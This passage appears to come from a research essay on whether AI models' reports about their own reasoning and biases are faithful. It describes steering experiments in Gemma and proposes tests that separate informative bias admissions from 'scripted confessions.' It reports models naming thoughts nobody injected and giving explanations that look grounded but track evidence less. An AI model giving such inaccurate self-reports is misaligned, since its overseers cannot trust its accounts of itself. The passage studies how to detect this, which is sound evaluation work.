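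Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed both possibilities in one model, Gemma. They found a pattern of activations associated with answering yes when asked about injected thoughts, and added it while the model answered. With the prompt that had reduced success to zero, this raised correct reports to 38.7%, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images, so the model had the information but had failed to report it. With the standard prompt, adding the same pattern raised false alarms to 83%, and the model named thoughts that nobody had injected.

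Training can also make explanations look better without making them more sensitive to the evidence. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) tested four models before and after training them on written reasons for judgments about images. The share of reasons grounded in the picture rose from 61.5% to 79.3%, but sensitivity to changes in the relevant visual evidence fell from 75.1% to 65.7%. The training was not aimed at getting models to admit bias, and none of the studies described here trained a video model to do so.

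To detect scripted confessions, researchers would have to measure how often a model admits a bias when the bias made no difference. Suppose that changing the background changes a model's answer on 200 of 1,000 clips. The table shows two ways the model could behave after training:

| Behavior after training | Admits relying on scenery, answer changes (200 clips) | Admits relying on scenery, answer stays the same (800 clips) |
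|---|---|---|
| Expected confession | 180 (90%) | 720 (90%) |
| Informative report | 140 (70%) | 40 (5%) |

The standard cue test would score expected confessions above informative reports because it includes only answers that changed. But expected confessions don't help a user decide which answers to doubt. When the model gives informative reports, 78% of its admissions concern answers that the background did affect.

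Even the informative pattern could come from general knowledge. A model might have learned that weather maps and basketball courts often mislead video models, and report relying on scenery whenever either appears. Researchers could test for this by making two copies of a model and training one to rely on scenery and the other on movement. They would then train both to report a third bias, such as following written hints, and ask both about scenery on the same clips.

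The most informative clips would be those on which both copies give the same answer but only one would change its answer if the background changed. The copies have the same general knowledge and see the same footage, so a difference between their reports must come from something else. If only the copy that depends on the background reports doing so, its report reflects something about how that copy works. If both report it, they have probably learned to give that report whether or not it is true.
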